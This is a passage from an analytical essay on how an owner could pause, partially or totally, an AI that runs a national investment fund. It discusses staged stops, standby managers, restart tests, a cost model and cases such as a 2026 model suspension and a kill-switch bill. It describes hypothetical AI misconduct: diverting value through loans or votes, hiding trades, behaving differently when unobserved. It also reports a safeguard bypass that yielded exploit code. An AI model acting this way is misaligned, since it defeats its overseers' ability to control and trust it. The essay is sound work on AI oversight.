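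The Act also bars the government from borrowing to cover budget spending while the fund has any capital left. If a halt made the money inaccessible in a year of low oil income, parliament might have to change the law before the government could borrow to fill the gap. The example fund's owner could avoid this by allowing such borrowing in advance. One month's payment to citizens is 3.75 billion, less than 0.4% of the country's annual output, so a government with good credit could probably borrow it for a few months.

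### Norway's pause in ethical exclusions

In November 2025 Norway suspended a much narrower power, the power to exclude companies from its oil fund on ethical grounds. Until then, an independent Council on Ethics could recommend excluding a company, for example because it made nuclear weapons or contributed to serious human rights abuses. Norges Bank made the final decision and sold the shares. Between 2015 and 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice, an average of eight a year, according to *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

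One of these sales was in August 2025, when the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the company's bulldozers were used in the war in Gaza. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the same reasoning could force the fund to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). Parliament asked for a review on 4 November, and temporary rules took effect three days later.

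The council still looks for companies that break the ethical criteria, but it can no longer recommend excluding them or placing them under observation. It passes its findings to Norges Bank, which can talk to the companies, vote against their directors or sell shares under its ordinary mandate, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The bank can therefore still sell a company's shares, but not as an ethical exclusion.

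The stop works in only one direction. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the bank may not exclude any more companies, but on the council's advice it may readmit those it excluded earlier. A one-way stop is often useful, for instance to let a fund recall shares but not lend more of them. However, the longer it lasts, the further it moves the fund in one direction, even if nobody has chosen that result.

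The council's work also became harder for outsiders to follow. The council uses the same threshold as before but no longer publishes its findings on companies that break the criteria, only its advice to readmit a company or end its observation. After nine months, former council member Cecilie Hellestveit argued that Norway had lost influence as an advocate of ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*).

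The temporary rules have no end date and apply until a new framework replaces them. The review committee delivered its report on 15 October 2026, the last day allowed, according to the Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). The report must then go to public consultation and to parliament. Its proposal to let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons drew furious criticism the same day, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The pause had by then lasted eleven months, and the dispute could prolong it.

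The fund could keep operating because the suspended power, Norges Bank's ability to exclude companies from the fund, was small. The bank continued to trade and vote, and no company depended on the suspended power to pay wages.

### How the authorities depend on each other

Each row of this matrix begins with the authority the operator stops, and the other cells give the effect on the authorities that continue.

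| Stopped | Trading | Voting | Loans to companies | Share lending | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading** | – | The fund cannot buy new shares to keep its 60% | Nobody can hedge loans in foreign currency | Nobody can sell bonds to return borrowers' cash | Only cash, dividends and loan repayments can pay for them |
| **Voting** | The AI can still sell a controlling stake | – | A borrower may fail to get approval for a merger that would save it | Lending costs the fund no votes it would have used | Nobody can replace directors who cut dividends |
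| **Loans to companies** | The AI can buy companies' bonds instead | Companies short of cash may need votes to issue shares | – | Little effect | Repayments bring in cash, but companies may cut dividends |
| **Share lending** | The fund loses some fees | Votes on lent shares return only after a recall | Little effect | – | Returning collateral uses cash |
| **Payouts** | Somebody has to invest the unspent cash | Little effect | More cash is available for loans | Little effect | – |

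If the example fund lends out a sixth of its shares in a company, it has exactly 50% of the votes left and can no longer win alone. To vote the lent shares, it must get them back before the record date, which determines who may vote. In Delaware, that date falls 10 to 60 days before the meeting. A stop on share lending should therefore block new loans but allow recalls.

Recalling shares may in turn require trading. To recall all the shares in the earlier lending example, the fund would have to return 5.1 billion in cash, so it would have to sell the 4 billion of bonds it had bought with that money. If the operator had stopped all trading, the fund might not get the shares back in time to vote.

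Payouts use up cash unless dividends or asset sales replace it. Suppose the fund has 10 billion in cash when trading stops, the companies delay their dividends, and all maturing loans are renewed. The fund can make two monthly payments of 3.75 billion but is 1.25 billion short for the third. If the home currency also falls by 2%, margin calls take 4 billion of that cash, and the fund is 1.5 billion short for the second payment.

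A trading stop can interrupt lending, because some loans need hedges. Suppose 10 billion of the fund's loans are in foreign currency, and the fund has contracts to exchange the repayments at a fixed rate. If the contracts expire during the stop and the home currency then rises by 5%, the loans lose about 0.5 billion in home-currency value. A careful loan officer might refuse to renew a loan that nobody could hedge, which would cut off the borrower. Permission to renew such a loan should include permission to renew its hedge.

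A manager that cannot trade can still give money away, most simply by making a cheap loan. If the AI lends a company 1 billion at 1% interest when similar borrowers pay 6%, it gives that company 50 million a year.

Votes can transfer more value. Suppose the fund owns 60% of a company worth 5 billion, and the AI votes to let the company issue 20% more shares to a favoured investor at half the market price. The investor pays 0.5 billion, so the company is then worth 5.5 billion and the original shares are worth 5.5 / 1.2, or about 4.58 billion. The original shareholders lose about 0.42 billion, including 0.25 billion lost by the fund. The fund's stake also falls from 60% to 50%, although the AI has not bought or sold anything.

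### A trading stop at the example fund

Suppose the operator finds that the AI has been paying too much for shares in a few companies. The operator cancels the AI's trading credential and notifies the banks hedging the foreign assets.

The trading row of the matrix then lists the work that somebody else has to do. Standby traders need permission to renew hedges, to sell bonds when borrowers return shares, and to sell foreign assets when cash runs low. They also need permission to buy new shares when a company issues them, so the fund can keep its 60%. The owner could let them trade up to, say, 5 billion a month without outside approval. A large fall in the currency would require more than that, so somebody would have to be available at short notice to approve it.

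The operator also has to limit the AI's loans and votes, because the AI could use either to do what it can no longer do by trading. The operator could still let it renew loans for the same amount, at an interest rate set by someone else, and vote according to the standing instructions described earlier. This would leave the AI almost no discretion over lending or voting.

A stop on loans would need different limits. The AI could still finance a favoured company by buying its bonds, so the operator would have to block those purchases too. Meanwhile, loan officers would renew the sound loans, and the AI could keep its hedges and continue paying citizens.

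Stopping share lending needs the fewest precautions. As long as a lending agent can recall shares and return collateral, the operator could keep lending stopped for years, as GPIF did.

All of this assumes that the fault affects only one authority. If the AI overpaid for shares because it misjudged the companies, it has probably misjudged some of its borrowers too.

### What separation costs

Ordinary decisions take longer when several people hold the authorities. Suppose a bank worth 10 billion wants to raise 1 billion by selling new shares at the market price. The fund has to vote for the plan, buy 0.6 billion of the shares and release the cash. An AI with all the authorities could do this in a day, while three separate holders acting one after another, each taking three business days, would need nine business days.

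Dividing authority between holders can also leave a transaction unfinished. If the holder of the votes approves the plan but the holder of trading authority does not buy, the fund ends up with 6 billion of a bank worth 11 billion. Its stake drops from 60% to about 55%, although neither holder intended that. Somebody has to be responsible for the whole transaction as well as for each part.

The owner also has more people to supervise. Five holders form ten pairs, and any pair might disagree or wait for each other. Even two holders need a lot of coordination. Norway's temporary rules require Norges Bank and the Council on Ethics to meet regularly, tell each other which companies they are examining, and agree on detailed procedures for sharing information. The two bodies must also meet the finance ministry together at least once a year.

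Norway's review committee wants to simplify this arrangement by having the council assess the ethical risk and Norges Bank alone decide how to respond, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee also wants the bank to rehearse its response to wars, because the bank may have to act quickly. The example fund's separate holders would need similar rehearsals, since most of them would have little to do until a halt began.

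Dividing authority among separate holders protects the fund only if they would not all make the same mistake. If the loan officers, voting officials and standby traders all took advice from the same AI model, a flaw in it could affect all their decisions at once, even though each had a separate credential. To avoid this, the owner would have to give at least some of the work to people or simpler programs that do not use the model.

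## In what order should a staged stop proceed, and how does it end?

An operator who finds a fault in the AI manager usually does not know at first how far it extends. A staged stop lets the operator restrict the AI a little at once and tighten the restrictions if the fault turns out to be worse. The least harmful and most reversible restrictions should come first. Capping the AI's trades does companies and citizens almost no harm, and the operator can lift the cap in a minute. Selling companies should come last because the owner may never get them back.

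### Five steps for the example fund

The limits and deadlines in this table are illustrative, and a real owner would have to adjust them.

| Step | What changes | Trigger | Time limit | Test for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on size and speed | The AI may trade at most 0.2 billion a day | An alarm, such as three purchases in a week at 5% above the market price | 5 business days | Investigators find a harmless explanation |
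| No new commitments | The AI may not buy shares, accept new borrowers or increase loans | Investigators find a real fault or cannot explain the alarm | 20 business days | Outsiders have tested a repair |
| Caretaker mode | The AI performs only listed duties, under rules that other people wrote | The fault affects a second authority, or nobody has a tested repair | 10 business days | Outsiders have tested a repair, and the AI's routine work is sound |
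| Handover | The AI loses all access, and a standby manager performs the listed duties | The AI breaks a limit, hides an action or makes mistakes in routine work | Three months from the start of caretaker mode | The AI meets the restart conditions |
| Restructuring | The owner replaces the AI, divides its work permanently or sells companies | The AI has not met the restart conditions in time | Parliament decides | None, because some changes are permanent |

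With a cap of 0.2 billion a day, the AI could trade at most 1 billion in the first five days. If it wasted a tenth of that, the fund would lose 0.1 billion, less than it receives in dividends on an average day.

The cap must not apply to payments the fund already owes or to loans it is renewing. If it also limited renewals to 0.2 billion of the roughly 0.6 billion of loans that mature each day, companies would have to repay the rest, and the mildest step would do some of the damage of a full lending stop.

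The operator can also skip steps. If investigators find that the AI has hidden a trade, the operator should go straight to the handover, because an AI that hides trades may also falsify its routine work.

If a deadline passes without a decision, the stop should tighten by one step. OpenAI has a similar rule for its AI agents. When its monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The PRA warns banks against automatic steps when selling their positions. The fund can automate its first four steps more safely because it sells no companies during them. Restructuring should always require a vote in parliament.

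### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An operator can impose a narrow stop only if the system allows it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic received an order that concerned some of its users, but had to cut off all of them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while a small group of partners used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

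The government used export controls. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it suspended both models for everybody.

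Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, Kahn (2026) reported the same night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could already switch off one model without affecting the rest, but it could not separate one group of users from another.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

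The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic considered this a minor problem, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before. Government researchers tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models.

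If the example fund had rented Fable 5 as its manager and had no replacement, it would have lost its manager on the Friday evening and got it back twelve business days later. By then, 7.5 billion of company loans would have matured. If the home currency had fallen on the Monday, the fund's banks could have ended its currency hedge on the Wednesday.

The fund could also receive a narrow order that it couldn't carry out. A court might forbid it to lend to companies owned by a suspected criminal. If 1% of borrowers fall under the order, it affects one or two of the 125 loans that mature each business day. If the fund had records of who owned each borrower, it could hold back those loans and renew the others. Without such records, it would have to hold back all 125 until somebody had checked them.

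Narrow stops therefore have to be prepared in advance. Axios reports that Salesforce, a software company, sells a tool that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the agent's credentials. But nobody can prepare for every order. Anthropic, for example, would have had to verify the nationality of a very large number of users in case a government asked for it. The fund's owner could at least build in separate stops for each authority, company, country and size of transaction.

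### The AI Kill Switch Act

The June suspension was one reason for a bill that would give the US government more direct power to stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

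The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. Suspending particular accounts or patterns of use would not have helped Anthropic in June, because it did not know which accounts belonged to foreigners.

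Lieu's office presents the bill as establishing a graduated response. The text is weaker. The Secretary of Homeland Security must only *consider* requiring companies to prepare graduated measures, which include:

- slowing the system down or limiting access to it
- disabling one of its capabilities
- suspending it or shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

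The secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but does not have to require any of them.

The bill is stricter about emergency orders, which must be proportionate to the incident. The secretary could issue one if an AI system interfered with a shutdown, hid its actions from monitoring, or pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage would also count. The way around Fable 5's safeguards does not obviously fit any of these. The Hugging Face case may not fit either, because the bill excludes structured testing and the breach began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

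A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and silence would count as a refusal. An answer could therefore take a week, which is too long for a fund that has margin to pay.

The fund would probably fall outside the bill because it uses the AI to manage its own money and does not sell access to the AI. But if the AI's supplier received an order, the fund would still lose its manager. The supplier would have to notify its users as far as practicable, though the bill gives those users no time to prepare.

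The bill also does not set an expiry date for an order or a test for ending one. It uses the term "deployment corrections", possibly taken from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), whose framework for AI incidents ends with a phase for recovery and follow-up. The bill requires an audit and a report to Congress but does not set out how a system returns to service.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

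### Which functions have to continue

Before moving operations to a backup, the owner has to know which ones cannot wait. Bank regulators face the same problem when they put a failing bank through resolution, a procedure that keeps its essential services running while shareholders and some lenders take the losses.

Under the Financial Stability Board's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), authorities should identify a bank's critical functions in advance. A function is critical if the bank performs it for outsiders and its sudden loss would probably harm them seriously, spread to others or undermine confidence. Authorities examine what would happen if the service stopped and how quickly other firms could replace it, then check whether the bank is large enough in that market for its failure to matter.

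By this test, renewing company loans is the example fund's most critical function, because other lenders could not take over all of it quickly. Paying citizens is also critical, although the government could take it over fairly easily if it had the bank details. GPIF's long suspension of share lending suggests that lending out shares is not critical. Voting is critical only when an important meeting is approaching.

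The FSB also asks whether a firm's competitors would be in trouble at the same time. In the example country they might be, because the halt would also make it harder for domestic banks to raise capital.

The guidance treats long-term lending as less urgent than payments because borrowers may not be affected by its loss for some time. That reasoning applies to the fund's new loans for future projects, but not to its renewals of existing loans.

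Banks also depend on services their customers never see, such as computer systems. The FSB calls these critical shared services, and its *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2016) covers how to keep them running. In the example fund, the AI is the shared service behind every critical function. Bank authorities would try to preserve such a service, but an operator who halts the AI has to remove it.

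### The standby manager

When a human chief executive loses the job, the staff normally stay. When US regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank, they removed its senior management, S&P Global reported. The FDIC, the agency that insures deposits, moved the bank's business into a temporary bank and appointed Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, to run it. It also offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work* (2023). The bank had 8,528 employees at the end of 2022. Mayopoulos did not need to know how to process a payment because thousands of the staff already did.

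If an AI does all of a fund's work, suspending it is like dismissing the chief executive and all 8,528 employees at once. The owner needs to replace the staff as well as the chief executive.

A full human replacement would be expensive, because the 250 reviewers needed for loan renewals alone would have little to do until a halt began. If a simple program renewed every loan whose borrower had paid on time and passed the other 5% to people, they would receive about six loans a day, which 13 reviewers could handle.

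The owner could also use another AI model as the standby manager. An earlier version of the same AI would know the work and could start within minutes, which is presumably why the Kill Switch Act mentions earlier versions. But it might share the fault. After the June order, Anthropic ran the reported technique on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software weaknesses. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout and now answers the requests that Fable 5's filter blocks. If the behaviour had been as dangerous as the government feared, switching to an older model would not have removed the danger.

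Shared faults also make it harder to check the suspended AI's past work. Suppose the AI wrongly approved 100 of a month's 2,500 loans, or 4%. A second model that also missed 4% of bad loans, but for unrelated reasons, would miss about four of those 100, while a model with exactly the same flaw would miss them all.

Before handing over any authority, the operator should test the standby manager on the cases that the AI got wrong. If it makes the same mistakes, people or a simpler program should take over the affected work.

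### Drills and shared records

The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that prepares for the failure of large banks, used to judge banks' readiness mainly from the documents they submitted. From 2026 it will rely mainly on tests, according to its *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026). Banks' self-assessments broadly matched the board's, but where they differed, banks often rated themselves fully compliant when the board found they still had work to do.

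A drill for the example fund could begin with the standby manager working on copies of the records while the AI remained in charge. Later, the operator could disconnect the AI from a twentieth of the loans for a week. The standby manager would have to renew about six loans a day, answer a simulated margin call before the deadline and pay a small group of citizens from the government register. An outside examiner should choose the date without warning the AI or the standby manager, because a real halt may come without notice, even on a Friday evening.

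The standby manager also needs records that do not depend on the AI. The Single Resolution Board found from past crises that banks under stress could not collect the necessary data quickly enough, and it now expects them to keep that data in a permanent, regularly updated store. Every evening, the fund could send the central bank copies of its loan contracts and margin agreements, along with lists of unsettled trades and upcoming shareholder meetings. If the AI prepared these files, someone would have to check a sample against the borrowers' and banks' own records, since the AI could leave something out.

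### When the AI may return

The owner should write the restart conditions before any halt, when nobody yet has a stake in the answer. Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not give details of the security concern, which makes it hard to know what would satisfy the people who imposed a stop. For the example fund, four conditions would be reasonable:

1. Investigators have found the cause and can reproduce the fault.
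2. People who did not build the repair have tested it.
3. The operator has cancelled any instructions the AI left behind and issued new credentials.
4. The AI has worked alongside the standby manager for a month without a serious mistake, making decisions that nobody carries out.

In that month the AI would judge about 2,500 loans. If it has an independent probability p of making a serious mistake on each loan, its chance of making none in n loans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, or 0.12% for 2,500 loans. A month without a serious mistake would therefore be good evidence that the AI makes fewer than about three a month on average.

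This calculation assumes that reviewers can recognise a bad loan immediately, though some loans take years to fail. It also assumes that the AI behaves the same way when its decisions have no effect as when they do. A dishonest AI might not, so the AI should return in stages, first under caretaker rules, then with permission to make new commitments under a low cap. The operator could restore its lending and voting powers separately, depending on where the fault was.

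The repaired AI may also be worse at its ordinary work, as Fable 5 was when its new filter blocked more harmless requests. If a new check wrongly rejected 2% of the fund's loans, 50 sound borrowers a month would lose 0.25 billion in financing unless people reviewed the rejections. So some of the standby reviewers should stay on after the restart.

If the AI does not meet the conditions within three months, parliament has to choose between restructuring the fund and extending the standby manager's term, so that the halt cannot continue indefinitely as Libya's freeze has. But the standby manager's powers should not expire on the deadline, because the fund would then have no manager. A safer rule would extend them by one month at a time and require a public vote on each extension after the first.

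## When is stopping everything at once still the better choice?

A staged stop gives the operator time to find out what is wrong, but a faulty AI can do a lot of damage in that time. A total stop is the better choice when the operator has strong reason to suspect serious harm and a partial stop would let much of it continue. The stop also has to be short, unless somebody is ready to do the AI's work.

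### The case for a total stop

A total stop is simple because the example fund's operator would make one decision instead of working out which authorities to suspend. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "Big Red Button", an easily triggered action that undoes whatever started the trouble or shuts it down. An unprepared organisation may have no other option. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no other option in June 2026, when it disabled two models for everybody under an order it called disproportionate. After a total stop, somebody would still have to make the fund's payments, which is harder than pressing the button.

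The operator can also check a total stop quickly. The custodian should accept no instructions from the AI, so a single accepted instruction proves that the stop has failed. During a trading stop, the custodian still receives legitimate loan renewals and payments from the AI, and somebody has to check that none has the same effect as a forbidden trade. Even with a total stop, the operator has to ask each bank which contracts the AI has already agreed to.

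An AI that loses every authority has no channel left through which to do harm. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed requiring AI chips to have a valid licence to run, so that withdrawing the licence would take away the AI's computing power, Axios reports. This would stop the AI even if the operator had overlooked one of its credentials.

However, other people may already be acting on the AI's advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off the source may prevent further damage but does not undo earlier damage. If a company has begun closing a factory because the AI recommended it, somebody still has to talk to the company's directors.

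The best argument for a total stop is that it needs no diagnosis. An operator who sees large unexplained losses may not know whether they come from trades, loans or votes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a precautionary shutdown can respond to a warning before anybody understands the problem. Libya's freeze probably protected some money from theft without anyone having to work out in advance who would have stolen it. But the operator still needs a diagnosis before the AI can safely return, and the stop becomes more expensive while investigators look for one.

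### The bank holiday of March 1933

In the American banking crisis of 1933, partial stops made things worse and a total stop helped. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to prevent one in Detroit from failing. According to *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009), this set off a national panic because it confirmed people's fear that their banks were unsafe. Cash in circulation rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March.

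By 4 March 1933 every state had restricted its banks. Banks had closed in 28 states, and in others customers could withdraw only a small part of their deposits, often 5%. President Roosevelt replaced these differing rules with a single national shutdown that began on Monday 6 March. For a week, Americans could not withdraw, transfer or deposit money, according to Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holiday of 1933*.

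Congress passed an emergency banking law on 9 March, and the Federal Reserve promised to supply unlimited currency to the banks that reopened. Silber regards this as, in effect, a full guarantee of their deposits. Banks began to reopen on 13 March, and by the end of the month people had returned two-thirds of the cash they had hoarded.

The economic historians Temin and Wigmore give the bank holiday little credit for the recovery in share prices, which they attribute to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation and a cheaper dollar. Silber replies that they overlook 15 March, the first day of trading after the holiday, when the Dow Jones index rose more than 15%.

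If Silber is right, a partial stop can do harm beyond its direct effects because it alarms people it has not yet affected. For instance, if the example fund's operator suspended only the AI's lending, foreign banks might worry about their currency contracts with the fund and ask for more collateral.

But the total stop worked in 1933 because the government had a convincing way to end it. Officials could not properly examine thousands of banks in a week, so the guarantee probably reassured depositors more than the inspections did. A guarantee would do less for the fund, because promising to cover an AI's losses does not make its decisions safer. The banks also still had staff to run them, unlike a fund run entirely by an AI.

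### A simple model of the choice

The operator has to weigh the harm the AI may be doing against the cost of stopping it. A simple model needs five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the AI is doing serious harm.
- *H* is the harm that a total stop would prevent.
- *λ* (lambda) is the part of that harm that a partial stop lets through.
- *C*<sub>P</sub> is the cost of a partial stop.
- *C*<sub>T</sub> is the cost of a total stop.

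The average loss the operator should expect from each choice is then:

- Doing nothing: *pH*
- A partial stop: *pλH* + *C*<sub>P</sub>
- A total stop: *C*<sub>T</sub>

A total stop beats a partial one when the harm that the partial stop lets through exceeds the extra cost of stopping everything:

*pλH* > *C*<sub>T</sub> − *C*<sub>P</sub>

Suppose a badly misbehaving AI would cost the example fund's country 30 billion a day, equal to about 1.6% of the fund's assets. A partial stop lets a fifth of this through and costs 0.1 billion a day, and a total stop costs 1 billion a day. All these figures are invented. They give three thresholds:

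- A partial stop beats doing nothing if *p* is above 0.1 / (0.8 × 30), or about 0.4%.
- A total stop beats doing nothing if *p* is above 1 / 30, or about 3.3%.
- A total stop beats a partial one if *p* is above 0.9 / (0.2 × 30), or 15%.

The table gives the expected loss per day, in billions, for four levels of suspicion.

| Probability of serious harm | Do nothing | Partial stop | Total stop | Best choice |
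|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1 | Do nothing |
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.22 | 1 | Partial stop |
| 10% | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | Partial stop |
| 20% | 6 | 1.3 | 1 | Total stop |

The 3.3% threshold matters only to an operator who cannot impose a partial stop. That operator should tolerate a 2% chance of serious harm, because a full stop would be expected to do more damage than it prevents. An operator who can impose a partial stop should do so at 0.4%, when the evidence is much weaker.

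Nobody could measure *p* to the nearest percent, and *H* is just as uncertain. If the AI might permanently give away control of a large part of the economy, *H* could be 300 billion a day, and a total stop would be better than a partial one whenever *p* was above 1.5%. An operator who suspects an irreversible loss therefore needs much less evidence to justify stopping everything.

### How the answer changes during a halt

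The model so far uses the same daily cost for a total stop, but that cost would rise as loans matured and payments fell due. Suppose it is 1 billion on the first day, 2 billion on the second, and so on, while a partial stop still costs 0.1 billion a day. On day *n*, continuing the total stop is better than switching to a partial one only if *p* is above (*n* − 0.1) / 6.

| Day of the halt | Cost of the total stop that day (billions) | Probability above which it beats a partial stop |
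|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 5 | 82% |
| 7 | 7 | Never |

By the seventh day, a partial stop is better even if the operator is certain the AI is causing harm. The real cost might also jump on the third day, when the fund's banks could end its currency hedge.

This favours an immediate, short total stop. The operator could stop everything at 20% suspicion and use the first day to find out which authorities are sound. If the suspicion then falls to 5%, a partial stop is enough. If it rises to 60%, the total stop is still the better choice on the third day but not on the fourth, by which time somebody else should be running the fund.

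The links between the fund's authorities change the answer too, because they raise *λ*. If the AI could do half of the harm through the powers a partial stop leaves it, a total stop would be better above 6% on the first day, instead of 15%. At *λ* = 0.9 all three thresholds meet at 3.3%, and above that a partial stop is never the best choice. In general, a partial stop can be the best choice only if:

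*λ* < 1 − *C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>

At the other extreme, if a partial stop let through less than 3% of the harm, a total stop would not be worth its extra cost even if the operator were certain of the fault. The operator therefore needs to know how much a partial stop would let through. If nobody has examined the links, it is safer to assume that *λ* is high.

### When people come to depend on the manager

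An operator may be unable to correct a manager that is too expensive to stop, even if the manager never resists. In the model, this happens when *C*<sub>T</sub> grows faster than *H*. If a total stop cost 15 billion a day instead of 1 billion, the operator would need to be more than 50% sure of serious harm before preferring the stop to doing nothing. Above 30 billion, the operator would prefer doing nothing even if serious harm were certain.

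Danielsson (2025) notes in *AI and financial stability* that exchanges have long had circuit breakers that suspend trading, but that once financial institutions depend on AI to function, shutting it down might cause more disruption than leaving it on. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access to stop a system can still find it very hard to do so if it has no workable alternative.

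This differs from the better-known worry that an AI would resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running. It finds that this argument needs substantial extra assumptions before it supports fears of a catastrophe, and that the experimental case needs much more evidence. Even if no AI ever resisted, the example fund's operator might hesitate, because missed payments would be obvious within days while the harm from the AI was only suspected.

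*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a whole society could reach this position without a sudden takeover. People influence the economy and the state directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because companies and governments need their work. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence can weaken. Competition pushes organisations to delegate more, and people look for ways around limits that cost them money. At the example fund, a minister looking for savings might cut the standby staff after a few quiet years.

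The example country is still far from that extreme, because its citizens earn far more in wages than they receive from the fund. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that, barring sabotage by a misaligned AI, even people without wages would keep the income from their capital, which AI could invest for them. But an owner that depends too heavily on its manager to suspend it has little protection against such sabotage.

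*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios on other grounds and notes that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. An interruption could help people recover some influence, but only if they could still do the work themselves.

The model also suggests that an owner can still correct a manager that is too expensive to stop all at once, if the owner can replace it gradually, one authority at a time. The danger is greatest when the owner has let every alternative disappear, because then even a partial stop is expensive.

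### Making a total stop affordable

A total stop costs much less if a standby manager takes over at the same moment. Suppose the cost falls from 1 billion a day to 0.3 billion. Above 1%, a total stop would then be better than doing nothing, and above 3.3% it would also be better than a partial stop. It could also last much longer, because loans and payments would continue.

The Bank of England is considering something similar for banks. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that banks may need "enhanced recovery", in which one bank could take over another's core functions (Seers, 2026). This can work for banks because other banks already know the business. The example fund has no peer in its country, so the owner would have to create and pay for its replacement.

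The replacement must also exist in practice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has closed down the manual process or let it decay. There must be enough people to take over, and they need regular practice and the skill to work without the AI. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* asks operators of infrastructure, such as chemical plants, to prove that people can still run it when the AI is unavailable or untrusted.

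Lost skills may be slow to return. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people learn in proportion to the skill they still have, so those who have lost nearly all of it hardly improve when the AI is gone, and recovery after a decade of delegation takes centuries. That seems far too pessimistic for a loan office, which could hire experienced staff from abroad or train new ones. The model is more useful as a guide to preserving skill. In one of its settings, people who did 20% of tasks without AI kept 92% more skill than those who did none without it. In the example fund, people would review a fifth of the maturing loans, which would give about 50 reviewers regular practice.

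Regular short stops would test everything else. Google's internal service Chubby was so reliable that other teams began to build systems that could not work without it. Google therefore took Chubby offline on purpose in any quarter when real failures had not caused enough downtime. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends occasional deliberate outages to prevent this kind of dependence.

The example fund could suspend its AI for one day each quarter in the same way. Companies would learn to keep enough cash for a day's delay, and banks would learn whom to call. With a standby manager ready, the four days would cost 1.2 billion a year, less than 3% of the dividends the fund receives. Without one, they would cost 4 billion, which few governments would keep paying for a precaution.

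One-day stops would not prove that the fund could manage for a month, because few loans mature in a day and the currency may not move. The owner would also need an occasional longer exercise, perhaps one month every two years, in which the standby manager did all the work.

Tests can also go wrong. Google's *Emergency Response* reports that most of the failures its engineers cause on purpose go as planned and reveal weaknesses or hidden dependencies, but some turn into real emergencies. In another case, Google's engineers made a change they were "pretty sure" was harmless, and it disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. A similar mistake at the fund could delay wages or payments to citizens, so the first one-day stop should be well away from payday, with the operator ready to restore the AI's credentials.
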